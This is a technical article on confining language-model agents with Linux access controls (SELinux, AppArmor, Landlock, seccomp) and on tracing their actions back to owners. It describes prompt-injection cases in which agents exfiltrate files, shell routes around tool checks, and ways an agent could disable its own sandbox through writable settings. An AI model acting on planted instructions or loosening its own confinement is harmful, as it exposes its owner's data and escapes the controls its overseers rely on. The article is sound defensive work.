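# Operating-system access controls for software agents and the attribution of their actions

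## Agents, processes and permissions: the background

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions on a computer for someone. In most current agents, a language model chooses the actions. A person types a request, the model responds with a command, and ordinary software runs it. Operating systems have long had access controls, which are rules about which programs may read, change or delete what, and administrators can use them to limit agents. These controls apply to accounts and running programs, but several agents can share one account, and one agent can start hundreds of programs. Limiting what an agent can do is therefore a separate problem from working out afterwards whose agent took a given action. An agent's owner is the person or organisation that deployed it and is answerable for it.

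A build server, which compiles and publishes software, has both problems on a small scale. Ana runs two agent sessions on it, A1 and A2, under her account `ana`. Ben runs one, B1, under `ben`. Releases are stored in `/srv/releases`, a directory owned by a third account, `deploy`. The administrator lets Ana and Ben switch to `deploy` without a password to publish, so all three of their agent sessions can switch to it too. At 14:03 a process running as `deploy` deletes `/srv/releases/41`, the current release.

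### From a tool call to a system call

Suppose that A1 deleted the directory after Ana asked for some disk space back. The model in A1 only produces text, some of which takes the form of a tool call, a structured message that here contains the command `sudo -u deploy rm -r /srv/releases/41`. The harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and keeps its session, extracts the command, runs it, and returns the output to the model. OpenAI describes this loop for its Responses API, where an orchestrator keeps passing results back until the task is complete. With an older tool, documented in OpenAI's *Local shell*, the developer's own code executes the commands on a local machine. OpenAI's sample code for this tool unpacks each call into a command, environment variables, a time limit, a user and a working directory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, never receives the user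 field, which is only text in the model's message even though it looks like an identity.

The kernel becomes involved when the harness starts a process, a running program with its own number. On Linux, the harness first calls `fork`, which makes a copy of the harness process. The copy then calls `execve`, which replaces the program it is running with another, in this case a shell (Linux man-pages, *execve(2)*, 2026). The shell starts `sudo` the same way, and `sudo` starts `rm`. Each process has its parent's number alongside its own, so while all of them are running, anyone with access to the process table can trace the chain of parents from `rm` back to the harness. After they exit, the chain can be traced only if something recorded it.

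Each process also carries user numbers, which the kernel uses to identify accounts. Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* lists four kinds. The effective user number matters most here because it normally determines what the process may do. For file access, Linux checks a fourth number, which follows the effective one unless a program deliberately separates them. A child process inherits its parent's user numbers. Ana started the harness, so it runs as `ana`, and so does the shell that the harness starts.

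Nobody decided to give A1 these permissions. They are ambient authority, meaning permissions a program holds because of the account it runs under and can use without pointing to a particular grant. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, observe that agents hold permissions comparable to their users', which violates the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, go further and place the agent "in effect at ring 0", the processor's most privileged level. That overstates A1's position on the build server, because A1 is a set of ordinary processes and the kernel still limits them to what `ana` and `deploy` may do. Within those limits the description is fair, because a command runs with the same authority whether the model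 is following Ana, a tool's output or a downloaded extension.

In the chain from harness to `rm`, each process inherits its effective user number until `sudo` changes it to that of `deploy`, and `rm` runs with the new number. To delete a file, `rm` has to make a system call, which is a request from a program to the kernel. The call is `unlink` or its newer form `unlinkat`. Deleting a release of 400 files in a single directory takes at least 401 calls, one for each file and one for the emptied directory. According to Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*, the kernel refuses the call if the process's effective user number lacks write access to the directory that contains the name. The call does not require write permission on the file itself. An administrator can set a "sticky bit" on a directory, which restricts deletion to the owner of the file or of the directory, but `deploy` owns both. The kernel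 therefore carries out all 401 requests and returns zero each time.

The kernel has thus handled a process number, the parent process's number, the user number of `deploy`, 401 names and 401 zeros, but no prompt, model, session A1 or purpose. In *Landlock*, Salaün describes system calls as the main contract between the Linux kernel and the programs above it, and these calls have no field for stating why a program makes them.

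Some decisions depend on the reason for an action. Gong and colleagues point out that deleting a file is safe when the user has named the target, but risky without authorisation or when the file is critical. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe how system monitoring loses this context. In their example, an agent sets out to refactor some code, reads a malicious web page and plants a backdoor instead, but a system monitor records only a `bash` process writing to a file. The harness has the conversation that the kernel lacks, but its log may stop at the command it launched. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a case where an agent's influence passed between processes through a file. Their kernel monitor reconstructed the chain, which was absent from the application's own trace. *ActPlane* (2026) adopts as a design rule that the agent has the context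 needed to write a policy, but the operating system must enforce it in order to cover every path.

### Permission checks and who sets the rules

Every permission check on Linux involves what Howells, in *Credentials in Linux*, calls a subject, an object and an action. The subject is nearly always a process. The object might be a file, a socket or another process. The kernel applies its rules to the action and the credentials of both subject and object to decide whether to allow the action.

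Under discretionary access control, the access rules are stored with each object. A traditional Unix file has a short mask that specifies what its user, its group and everyone else may do with it, and the account that owns the file can change the mask. Under mandatory access control, an administrator writes rules that cover all subjects and objects on the system, regardless of what a file's owner would prefer. In SELinux, for instance, the kernel keeps a label on each process and object, and uses the two labels to look up whether the process may perform the requested operation on the object.

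With agents the difference has a practical edge, because the discretion belongs to the account and not to the human being. Say Ana removes write permission from one of her own directories to keep A1 out. A1 can put the permission back with a single `chmod`, since as far as the kernel is concerned A1 is `ana`. Under a mandatory rule that command gains it nothing. (Linux also lets any process restrict itself without an administrator's help, through Landlock.)

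The Linux kernel supports mandatory rules through a framework called Linux Security Modules. The framework consists of hooks, which are calls at critical points in the kernel's code where a module can examine an operation and refuse it, and fields in the kernel's data structures where a module can store its labels. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, traces the design to 2001, when the US National Security Agency presented SELinux and Linus Torvalds responded by sketching a general framework that any security project could use. The framework entered the mainstream kernel in December 2003. The paper notes that the framework adds no security by itself. The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Module Usage* identifies its primary users as the mandatory access control systems SELinux, Smack, Tomoyo and AppArmor. Assessing a server therefore involves reading the file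 `/sys/kernel/security/lsm`, which lists the active modules, and then checking what policy each one has loaded.

The idea behind such hooks predates Linux. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) considered computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might be hostile and able to write programs. He proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested. Anderson compared Honeywell's GCOS III with this standard and found that it suspended its memory checks whenever the supervisor program worked on a user's behalf. The supervisor itself could not qualify as the monitor because, with its supporting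 software, it ran to some 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, so it fails the size requirement by more than GCOS did, and anyone who relies on it accepts that. Anderson's other two requirements still distinguish good agent controls from bad ones. Li and colleagues apply all three to rules written in a system prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one directory. Such a rule fails all three because the model may not follow it, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify its effect. A check inside the harness's file tool does better, but it covers only that tool. In experiments with three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found that a write that the file tool refused could go through the shell instead. Both routes end in system calls, so a check in the kernel covers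 both.

### The confused deputy

Even a flawless reference monitor would have allowed the 14:03 deletion if its rules let `deploy` delete releases. Hardy (1988) named this kind of failure in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a nearly true story from about 1977.

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL, and one user gave that name for the debugging output. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system opened the file, and the billing information was lost.

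Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds each inadequate. The compiler could refuse any output file in SYSX, but some users have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but it would then need a new exception for every sensitive file added. The code that wrote the output was correct when written and became wrong when someone other than its author granted the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using. He proposed capabilities, references that both designate a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to BILL would have no capability for BILL to give. Linux has a related but more limited mechanism. Howells explains that when a process opens a file, the kernel attaches that process's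 credentials to the open file and should check later operations against them, in case the file passes to a more privileged process.

Indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, is a confused deputy problem in Hardy's original sense, as Li and colleagues argue. Zheng and colleagues staged such an attack by telling a development agent to clone and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of accounts, and sent the contents to a collection server using a command disguised as a build step. On an ordinary Linux machine every account may read that file, so the usual permission check would allow the read. The agent is also worse off than Tymshare's compiler in one respect. The compiler took the user's file name as a file name, but an agent's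 model receives its owner's request and a stranger's web page as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Containment, identification, attribution and accountability

People who say that an agent is "under control" may mean any of four things, and on the build server these come apart.

Containment limits what an agent can do. If a mandatory rule bars every process descended from an agent's harness from deleting anything under `/srv/releases`, the 14:03 deletion fails, and the system doesn't need to identify which of A1, A2 or B1 attempted it. Identification establishes which agent is acting, and for whom, before it acts. For example, B1 would have to present a credential issued to that session and to Ben before it could use `deploy`. Attribution links an action to a session, an agent and an owner after it has happened. An investigator might trace the deletion back to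 A1 and Ana, perhaps using the login UID, a user number that Linux audit keeps through the switch to `deploy`. Accountability means that someone can be made to explain the action, repair it or bear its consequences. For instance, Ana may have to restore release 41 and tell her team how it vanished.

Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. A log can identify A1 beyond doubt even if no one in the company has the standing to ask Ana for anything. A team can also have accountability without attribution if it agrees that its lead answers for whatever `deploy` does. That arrangement is crude, but it gets the release restored.

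In classical computer security, the system first identifies the user, then authorises each action against that identity and records it under the same name. Anderson described his reference monitor as "predicated upon positive identification (authentication) of all users at all times", and he left the means of identifying them outside the concept. An agent, according to Li and colleagues, has no principal of its own, meaning no identity to which a system could attach permissions. The system therefore often authorises and records an agent's action before anyone asks whose agent it was. At 14:03 the kernel correctly identifies the user as `deploy` and authorises the action, and any record made from the effective user number alone will name `deploy`. Had the kernel refused, the administrator would still have known only that something running as `deploy` had tried to delete a release, and not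 whose agent it was.

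## Confining an agent with mandatory access control

To make the 14:03 deletion fail, the administrator needs a rule that still applies to A1 after `sudo` switches it to `deploy`. Ordinary file permissions cannot provide one because they depend on the account, but SELinux can because its labels are separate from it. AppArmor instead checks a file's path against the program's profile. Landlock lets a process give up access for itself and for everything it starts afterwards.

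Setting up SELinux or AppArmor takes four steps: listing what the agent needs, writing rules that allow it, running the agent for a while in a mode that only logs violations, and enforcing the rules. Some deployments have not taken the first step. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes two systems that let their agents run arbitrary code, access the whole filesystem and open outbound connections. It recommends SELinux or AppArmor to keep files inaccessible even when an agent follows malicious instructions.

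### From a list of needs to enforced rules

A1 needs to write to its project in `/home/ana/project`, read and run programs under `/usr`, and reach the model vendor over the network. It doesn't need access to Ana's SSH keys in `/home/ana/.ssh` or to `/srv/releases`. The full list is longer, since compilers write temporary files to `/tmp`, many programs read settings from `/etc`, and the harness has its own settings. *AgentBound* (2025) automates writing such permission lists for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and reports high accuracy. A coding agent's needs are harder to list, because an MCP server usually has a fixed set of functions, while an agent with a shell might need anything a developer needs.

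Once the rules exist, an administrator can test them before enforcing them. In SELinux's permissive mode, the kernel allows each access that the rules would refuse, but logs it. AppArmor's complain mode does the same. In SELinux, an administrator can make a single type of process permissive, with a command such as `semanage permissive -a agent_t`, and leave the rest of the server protected. The log from a permissive run differs from the one enforcement would produce. Red Hat's *Using SELinux* explains that a program that cannot read a directory may stop there in enforcing mode, but in permissive mode it continues into the directory and generates more log entries. SELinux also checks its rules after ordinary permissions, so its log omits any access that those permissions already refused.

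The tool `audit2allow` conveniently turns logged denials into proposed rules, but those rules can grant more access than a program needs. In Red Hat's worked example, a small daemon needs to write to one file, `/var/log/messages`. The tool proposes a ready-made set of permissions that covers every file with the general log label and also lets the daemon list the log directories. Red Hat warns that such proposals can be wrong and shows how to expand one into its individual rules before accepting it.

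A daemon's log mostly shows what the daemon needs, but an agent's log may also show access it attempted by mistake or because somebody planted an instruction in a file. If A1 tries to read Ana's SSH key during the trial, `audit2allow` will propose a rule that allows it, so someone has to review the proposed rules and remove that one. An agent also seldom does the same work twice, so a week's trial won't reveal everything it needs.

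In a May 2026 article on agent security, Red Hat describes the opposite order for OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents. The agent starts with little access, and when its requests are refused, the software proposes additions to the policy, which a person approves or rejects. This interrupts more work at the start, but it still seems the better order for an agent that could reach anything valuable, because harmful actions are blocked while the administrator learns what the agent does.

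An agent's domain can stay permissive even after an administrator tries to end the trial. The command `semanage permissive -d agent_t` ends it only if the policy's source has no `permissive` line of its own, and `sepolicy generate` writes one into every new policy. Red Hat's walkthrough, for example, states that SELinux prevents the new daemon from accessing the log file, but the record printed below ends in `permissive=1`, which means that the access was allowed. The command `getenforce` doesn't reveal the problem because it reports the mode of the whole system and prints `Enforcing` even when the agent's domain is permissive.

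### SELinux types and transitions

SELinux calls its label a context. A1's might be `unconfined_u:unconfined_r:agent_t:s0:c101`, which consists of an SELinux user, a role, a type and a level. Most rules use only the type, and for a process the usual word for its type is domain. An allow rule has four parts, as *Concepts*, a 2006 textbook chapter on SELinux, sets out: the type of the process, the type of the object, the class of object and the permissions. For example:

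```
allow agent_t agent_project_t : file { open read write };
```

This rule lets a process in the domain `agent_t` open, read and write ordinary files of type `agent_project_t`. If no rule allows an access, the kernel refuses it, even if the process runs as root. An access must also pass the ordinary permission checks, which a rule cannot override.

None of this affects A1 until it runs in `agent_t`. By default, Red Hat Enterprise Linux maps every Linux user, including administrators, to the SELinux user `unconfined_u`. Ana's shell therefore runs in `unconfined_t`, a domain with few restrictions, and a harness she starts from it inherits that domain. So a server can be in enforcing mode and still hardly restrict its agents.

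The process changes domain when it calls `execve`. *Concepts* explains this with `passwd`, which lets ordinary users change their passwords, and the same pattern fits a harness. Three allow rules must permit Ana's shell to execute the harness file, the harness file to serve as an entry point to `agent_t`, and a process in `unconfined_t` to move to `agent_t`. A separate `type_transition` statement makes the move happen by default. Without it, the starting process has to request the new context.

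The entry-point rule matters most for `passwd`, because its domain can rewrite the password file and no other program should enter it. A1's domain, `agent_t`, has fewer rights than Ana's shell, so the transitions out of it matter more. A single transition from `agent_t` to a broader domain would undo the confinement. According to the manual page *sepolicy-transition(8)*, the command `sepolicy transition -s agent_t` lists every domain that a process in `agent_t` can reach.

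Here is the core of a policy for A1. A complete one also needs rules for the terminal, temporary files and the network.

```
type agent_t;
type agent_exec_t;
type agent_project_t;
role unconfined_r types agent_t;

# entering the domain
allow unconfined_t agent_exec_t : file { getattr read execute };
allow agent_t agent_exec_t : file { entrypoint read map execute };
allow unconfined_t agent_t : process transition;
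type_transition unconfined_t agent_exec_t : process agent_t;

# reaching and changing the project
allow agent_t { root_t home_root_t user_home_dir_t } : dir search;
allow agent_t agent_project_t : dir { search open read getattr
      write add_name remove_name create rmdir };
allow agent_t agent_project_t : file { create open read write append
      getattr rename unlink map execute execute_no_trans };

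# reading and running what is in /usr
allow agent_t { usr_t bin_t lib_t } : dir { search open read getattr };
allow agent_t { usr_t bin_t lib_t } : file { open read getattr
      map execute execute_no_trans };
```

The SSH keys do not appear in it. Ana's `.ssh` directory has the type `ssh_home_t`, and A1 cannot access the directory without a rule for that type. The administrator then labels the project with `semanage fcontext -a -t agent_project_t '/home/ana/project(/.*)?'`, which stores the intended label, and `restorecon -R /home/ana/project`, which applies it. The harness program needs the label `agent_exec_t`, which the administrator sets in the same way.

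Under this policy, the 14:03 command fails because A1 may not execute `/usr/bin/sudo`, which has its own type, `sudo_exec_t`. Even if the administrator let A1 run `sudo` without leaving its domain, `rm` would run as `deploy` but still in `agent_t`, and no rule lets `agent_t` delete a release. If Ana wants A1 to publish, the administrator can write a small publishing program with its own domain, which may add releases but not remove them, and allow A1 to transition to that domain, as in the `passwd` example.

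### Separating two agents of the same type

A1 and A2 both run as `ana` in `agent_t`, so neither the account nor the type separates them. SELinux can separate them with categories, which are numbered c0 to c1023. To access a file, a process must hold every category that the file has. The administrator could start A1 with category c101 and A2 with c102, and give each session its own copy of the project labelled with the same category. Container software on Red Hat's system already does something similar with pairs of categories, such as c270 and c963 for one container in the documentation. The 1,024 categories form enough pairs for 523,776 separate sessions.

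In the standard policy, the category check applies only to some kinds of process, such as containers and virtual machines. The administrator has to add `agent_t` to the attribute `mcs_constrained_type` before the check applies to A1. Any process also passes the check on a file that has no category, so if the administrator assigns categories to the sessions but not to the files, A1 and A2 can still overwrite each other's work.

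### AppArmor profiles, and when labels or paths serve better

AppArmor attaches a profile to a program by the program's path, and its rules name files by path as well. A profile for A1 could look like this:

```
profile agent /usr/local/bin/agent {
  /usr/** mrix,
  /home/ana/project/** rwkix,
}
```

The letters stand for permissions: `r` for read, `w` for write, `k` for locking, `m` for mapping a file into memory as code, and `ix` for executing a program under the same profile. A1 cannot access anything the profile omits, such as `/home/ana/.ssh`. `px` would instead run a program under its own profile, and `ux` would run it without one. A single `ux` rule for `/usr/bin/bash` would therefore let A1 run any command without AppArmor confinement. AppArmor has no categories, so A1 and A2 would need separate profiles, which a launcher can select by name.

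An administrator who already runs SELinux or AppArmor will normally keep it. Red Hat's distribution enforces SELinux from installation, and SUSE's *SLES SELinux* documents the same default for version 16.0 of its server system, while Ubuntu uses AppArmor. For an administrator who can choose, the decision depends on how the files are handled.

Labels suit a secret that stays in the same file while the file's path changes. A file can also have several paths at once, for instance when an administrator uses a bind mount to make a directory appear in a second place. SELinux applies the same label whichever path A1 uses, whereas a path rule covers only the paths its author anticipated. If a backup tool mounts Ana's home directory a second time at `/mnt/backup`, a profile that allows reading `/mnt/**` exposes her keys.

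Path rules suit a workspace where files are often created, moved and deleted. A new file under `/home/ana/project` falls under the path rule at once, whichever program created it. SELinux usually covers new files too, because a new file takes its type from its parent directory by default, as CentOS's *TE Rules* explains. But `mv` keeps a file's old label when the move is within a single filesystem, so a file that Ana moves into the project may stay unreadable to A1. More seriously, if she moves the script `release.sh` from the project to the top of her home directory, it keeps the type `agent_project_t`, and A1 can still edit a script that Ana now thinks of as hers. Running `restorecon` after such a move corrects the label. Path rules also suit network filesystems, since SELinux by default gives everything on an NFS mount the single type `nfs_t`.

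A missing label on the harness does more damage than a missing label on a data file. If Ana installs the harness in her home directory, or starts it as `node harness.js`, the file the kernel executes lacks the label `agent_exec_t`, so no domain transition takes place and A1 runs in `unconfined_t` with no error message. Running `ps -eZ` while the agent works shows which domain it is in.

### Landlock, from ruleset to restriction

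Landlock needs no labels, system-wide policy or administrator. Salaün describes the current version in kernel documentation dated October 2026. The simplest way to use it with an agent is through a launcher, a small program that restricts itself and then replaces itself with the harness.

The launcher first calls `landlock_create_ruleset` with a list of the rights that the ruleset handles. The kernel will refuse these rights except where a rule allows them. It does not restrict rights missing from the list, except for moving or linking files between directories, which Landlock refuses by default. Omitted rights are a common source of holes. For instance, deleting files and deleting directories are separate rights from writing, so a ruleset that handles only writing lets A1 delete whatever Ana can delete.

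For each rule, the launcher then opens a directory and passes it to `landlock_add_rule` with the rights to allow in that directory and everything beneath it. Rules can only grant access, so if one lets A1 read `/home/ana`, no other rule in the ruleset can exclude `/home/ana/.ssh`. Salaün therefore advises granting access to directories as far down the tree as possible.

The launcher then sets an attribute called `no_new_privs`, which prevents any program it executes from gaining privileges. A process without administrative rights must set this attribute before it can apply a Landlock ruleset. As a side effect, A1 can no longer switch to `deploy` on the build server, because `sudo` works by gaining privileges when it starts.

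Last, the launcher calls `landlock_restrict_self`. This puts it in a Landlock domain, the set of restrictions that a process has placed on itself and its descendants and cannot remove. (The word has nothing to do with SELinux's domains.) In shorthand, the launcher for A1 does the following:

```
handle  all filesystem rights, TCP, UDP, signals, Unix sockets
allow   /usr               execute, read files, list directories
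allow   /home/ana/project  the same, plus write, truncate, create,
                           delete, move between directories
allow   TCP connections to port 443
set     no_new_privs
restrict self, then execute the harness
```

Every process that the harness starts from then on inherits the domain. Processes that were already running do not, and files that the launcher opened beforehand stay usable, so the launcher should close any that A1 must not have. Landlock's network rules restrict connections by port, not by address, so a rule that allows port 443 lets A1 connect to most of the web.

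A process in a domain can restrict itself again, which adds a layer. Suppose the harness starts a test run and gives that process a second ruleset that limits its writes to `/home/ana/project/build`. The kernel permits an access only if both layers allow it, so listing `.ssh` as readable in the second ruleset would have no effect, because the first layer still denies it. A harness can therefore choose limits for each tool call without loosening Ana's. It should add them in the child process, because the kernel allows at most 16 layers, and a harness that restricted itself for every call would soon reach that limit.

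### Interface versions and older kernels

Landlock has expanded through a series of numbered versions since it appeared in Linux 5.13, and a program can query the kernel for its Landlock version.

| Version | What it added | What happens on an older kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moving and linking files between directories | The kernel always refuses it |
| 3 | Truncating files | A1 can empty any file that Ana can write |
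| 4 | TCP, by port | A1 can connect to any port |
| 5 | Commands to devices | A1 can send any that Ana's account may send |
| 6 | Signals, and abstract Unix sockets | A1 can kill A2 |
| 7 | Choice of which refusals to log | The launcher has no say |
| 8 | Restricting all threads of a process at once | Other running threads stay free |
| 9 | Connecting to Unix sockets that have a path | A1 can use programs that listen on one |
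| 10 | UDP, by port | A1 can send data out over UDP |
| 11 | Setting `no_new_privs` together with the restriction | The launcher sets it separately |
| 12 | Linux capabilities and namespaces | A1 may be able to create its own namespaces |

Version 9 matters for Ana's keys. Many developers run `ssh-agent`, a program that holds unlocked keys and signs with them for any process of the same user that connects to its socket. On a kernel with version 8, A1 cannot read the key file, but it can use that socket to log in to other servers as Ana. Version 12 deals with Linux capabilities, which are separate parts of root's power and unrelated to the capabilities Hardy proposed. Any process that can create a user namespace, a separate view of the system's accounts, holds all of these capabilities inside it. This exposes parts of the kernel that ordinary processes never reach. Salaün notes that `no_new_privs`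 does not prevent this and recommends restricting capabilities and namespaces together.

The sample code in the documentation checks the version and then drops every right that the kernel does not support. If Landlock is missing, the code prints a message and returns without an error. This best-effort approach suits the purpose Salaün gives in his earlier paper on Landlock. The developer of a document viewer cannot know which kernel its users have, and some protection is better than none. An administrator with one build server, however, can know which kernel it runs. If A1's safety depends on version 9, a launcher that silently continues on version 6 leaves the administrator believing in a protection that does not exist. The launcher should refuse to start the agent unless the version it needs is available.

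A launcher from 2024 running on a kernel from 2026 can restrict only the access rights that existed when its author compiled it. Landlock works this way so that a system update cannot break a program by restricting it further. An administrator who upgrades the kernel therefore gets no new Landlock restrictions until someone also updates the launcher.

### Two file openings, step by step

Suppose the build server uses both the SELinux policy and the Landlock launcher, and A1 opens `/home/ana/project/main.c` for writing. The kernel walks down the path through `/`, `home`, `ana` and `project`, checking the ordinary search permission and then SELinux's at each directory. The file's ordinary permissions let its owner write, and A1 runs as the owner. SELinux looks up `agent_t`, `agent_project_t` and the class `file`, finds a rule that allows `open` and `write`, and compares the categories, which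 match. Landlock works upwards from `main.c` until it finds the rule on `project` that allows writing. All the checks pass, so the kernel opens the file for A1.

Now A1 tries to read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa`. Only the owner may read this file, but A1 runs as `ana`, so ordinary permissions would allow it. SELinux blocks the attempt at the `.ssh` directory because `agent_t` may not search directories of type `ssh_home_t`. The denial record lists the directory `.ssh` and the operation `search`, so anyone looking for `id_rsa` in the log will miss it.

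With Landlock alone, the walk would succeed, since Landlock has no right for passing through a directory. The kernel would refuse access when it opened the file and found no rule on `id_rsa`, `.ssh`, `ana`, `home` or `/` that allows reading. Either way, the program receives `EACCES`, the ordinary "permission denied" error. A model may well treat this as a problem with the file's mode and try `chmod`.

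Under SELinux that attempt fails too. Landlock, however, cannot yet restrict `chmod`, `chown` or `stat`, so with Landlock alone A1 could make the key and the directories above it readable to every account on the server. A1 still could not read the key, but B1 could if Ben ran it without restrictions.

### Whether a self-imposed restriction is mandatory

Salaün describes mandatory access control as something set up by someone with more privileges than the user, and sandboxing as something anyone can use. By that standard, Landlock is not mandatory access control, because a process applies it to itself.

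The distinction makes little difference for A1, which did not choose the rules. Once the launcher has restricted itself, neither A1 nor any program it starts can lift the restriction, and Red Hat points out that even root cannot. The distinction does matter for Ana, because she can start the harness without the launcher whenever the rules get in her way. An administrator can prevent this by applying Landlock earlier, in the service that starts user sessions, so that Ana's own shell already runs in the domain. Salaün anticipates such nesting in his paper, with one layer for the system, one for the session and one for the application. A restriction applied to the session binds Ana as firmly as an SELinux policy would. Whether Landlock binds an agent's owner therefore depends on who controls the process that applies the restriction, and on whether the owner can start the agent some other way.

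A1 may also be able to switch off its sandbox for later sessions by tampering with stored settings, a risk that Salaün warns about. Many harnesses read settings from a file in the project directory, where A1 has to be able to write. If one of those settings turns the restriction off, A1 can change it and start its next session without that restriction. SELinux and AppArmor policies lie outside the project, so A1 cannot disable them this way. However, A1 can still edit the project's build script, which runs with all of Ana's permissions when she runs it from her own shell. The launcher's settings should therefore be stored where A1 cannot write, and Ana should build the project under the same restrictions as A1.

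### Evidence from tests

Few tests have applied these controls directly to AI systems. *Securing AI model deployments with SELinux* (ADMIN Magazine, 2025) reports experiments on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 with an image-recognition model, ResNet-18, behind a small web interface. The testers tried to modify the model, run unauthorised workloads, steal files and tamper with directories, once in permissive mode, where only ordinary permissions could stop them, and once in enforcing mode. The article concludes that SELinux blocked unauthorised access, modification and misuse of computing resources. The comparison is fair because the two conditions differ only in whether SELinux enforces its policy. But the model was the target of the attacks and ran no commands itself, so the experiments did not test whether an agent could still do useful work under the policy.

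*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) comes closer to that question, although with a different kernel. seL4 is a very small kernel, formally verified for specific configurations, that decides every access by capabilities in Hardy's sense. The paper used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material agents read. Limits enforced by the kernel cut successful attacks from 48% to 7%, and the agents still completed their tasks. The result supports the general approach of putting the limit in the kernel, but the figures do not carry over to Linux, because a Linux policy written by hand may be much looser than the one in the experiment.

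The attacks that still succeeded used functions the agents had permission to call. A1 is exposed in the same way, because its rules let it read the whole project and connect to any host on port 443. A planted instruction could make it send Ana's source code to an attacker's server, and SELinux and Landlock would allow every step.

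## Filtering an agent's system calls

Most of the commands that A1 runs, such as compilers, don't need the internet. The harness needs a connection to reach the model, but it can keep its own while denying network access to each command it starts. On Linux it can do this with a seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each system call to allow or refuse it. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses Landlock to limit where commands can write and seccomp to block their network calls. Blocking those calls makes it much harder for a planted instruction to make a shell command upload Ana's source code.

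A filter is less precise than SELinux or Landlock because it allows or blocks a system call with little information about the file or host involved. The Linux kernel documentation page *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". The main purpose of filtering is to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, since A1 cannot exploit a bug in a system call it cannot make.

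### What a filter receives and returns

Developers write seccomp filters in BPF, an instruction set originally used to select network packets. The kernel runs the filter before carrying out each system call that a process requests. The filter receives 64 bytes: the number of the call, a code for the processor architecture, the address of the instruction that made the call, and six 64-bit arguments. It receives no information about the account, the SELinux label or the parent process, and it keeps no record of earlier calls.

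The filter returns one of eight verdicts, which Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* lists in order of precedence:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| KILL_PROCESS | Ends the whole process |
| KILL_THREAD | Ends only the thread that made the call, which can leave the process in a broken state |
| TRAP | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| ERRNO | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter chooses |
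| USER_NOTIF | Holds the call and passes it to a supervisor process |
| TRACE | Passes the call to an attached debugger |
| LOG | Logs the call and carries it out |
| ALLOW | Carries out the call |

A process can have several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call and applies the verdict that ranks highest in the table. If Ana's launcher installs a filter that refuses `ptrace` (the call debuggers use to control other processes), A1 cannot override the refusal by adding a second filter that allows it.

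Child processes inherit the filters, which stay in place when a process executes a new program. Within a process, however, a new filter normally covers only the thread that installs it. A harness with several threads should therefore install the filter in the child process it creates for each command, just before the child executes it.

The kernel does not always log refused calls. It never logs an ALLOW verdict, and it normally logs an ERRNO verdict only if the launcher installed the filter with the flag `SECCOMP_FILTER_FLAG_LOG` or the audit system is tracking the process. An administrator who wants to know what A1 attempted should set the flag. The LOG verdict is useful for a trial run, as SELinux's permissive mode is.

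A process without administrative rights must set `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter, as with Landlock. The Linux man-pages describe the attack this prevents. Suppose A1 installed a filter that skipped every `setuid` call but reported success, and then started a program that runs as root. Such a program often calls `setuid` to give up its root privileges before it handles the user's input. Because the call falsely reported success, the program would go on to process A1's input as root. With `no_new_privs` set, the program never gains root privileges.

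### A filter for A1's commands

The following filter denies internet access to a command that A1 runs. It is in shorthand, but each line corresponds to one BPF instruction.

```
 1  load the architecture
 2  if it is not x86-64, go to 9
 3  load the call number
 4  if it is 0x40000000 or more, go to 9
 5  if it is 425 (io_uring_setup), go to 10
 6  if it is not 41 (socket), go to 11
 7  load the low half of the first argument
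 8  if it is 1 (AF_UNIX), go to 11, otherwise go to 10
 9  return KILL_PROCESS
10  return ERRNO with EPERM, "operation not permitted"
11  return ALLOW
```

Lines 1 and 2 are necessary because call numbers depend on the architecture. Number 41 is `socket` for a 64-bit program, but for a 32-bit program it is `dup`, which duplicates a reference to an open file. The same machine accepts both kinds of call, so without the architecture check a command could open a socket using the 32-bit number. The Linux kernel documentation describes omitting this check as the biggest pitfall in writing filters. Line 4 covers x32, a third set of call numbers that shares x86-64's architecture code and can be recognised only by a high bit in the number.

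Line 5 blocks io_uring, an interface that lets a program send requests to the kernel through shared memory. These requests can open sockets, and the kernel does not run the filter on them.

Lines 6 to 8 handle `socket`. Its first argument is the address family, where 1 means a Unix socket for communication within the machine, 2 means IPv4 and 10 means IPv6. Line 7 loads only the lower half of the argument because BPF works in units of 32 bits. That half is enough because the kernel ignores the upper half for `socket`. A filter that compared the whole 64-bit value with a list of forbidden families would miss IPv4 if a program set a stray bit in the upper half. Line 8 allows only Unix sockets, so this filter doesn't need a list of forbidden families.

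When A1 now runs `curl`, the program fails as soon as it tries to create an internet socket. A test suite that starts a web server on the local machine fails the same way, even though its traffic would never leave the build server. The filter cannot make an exception for local traffic, because a program specifies the address only later, in `bind` or `connect`. If the project's tests include a 32-bit program, line 9 kills it.

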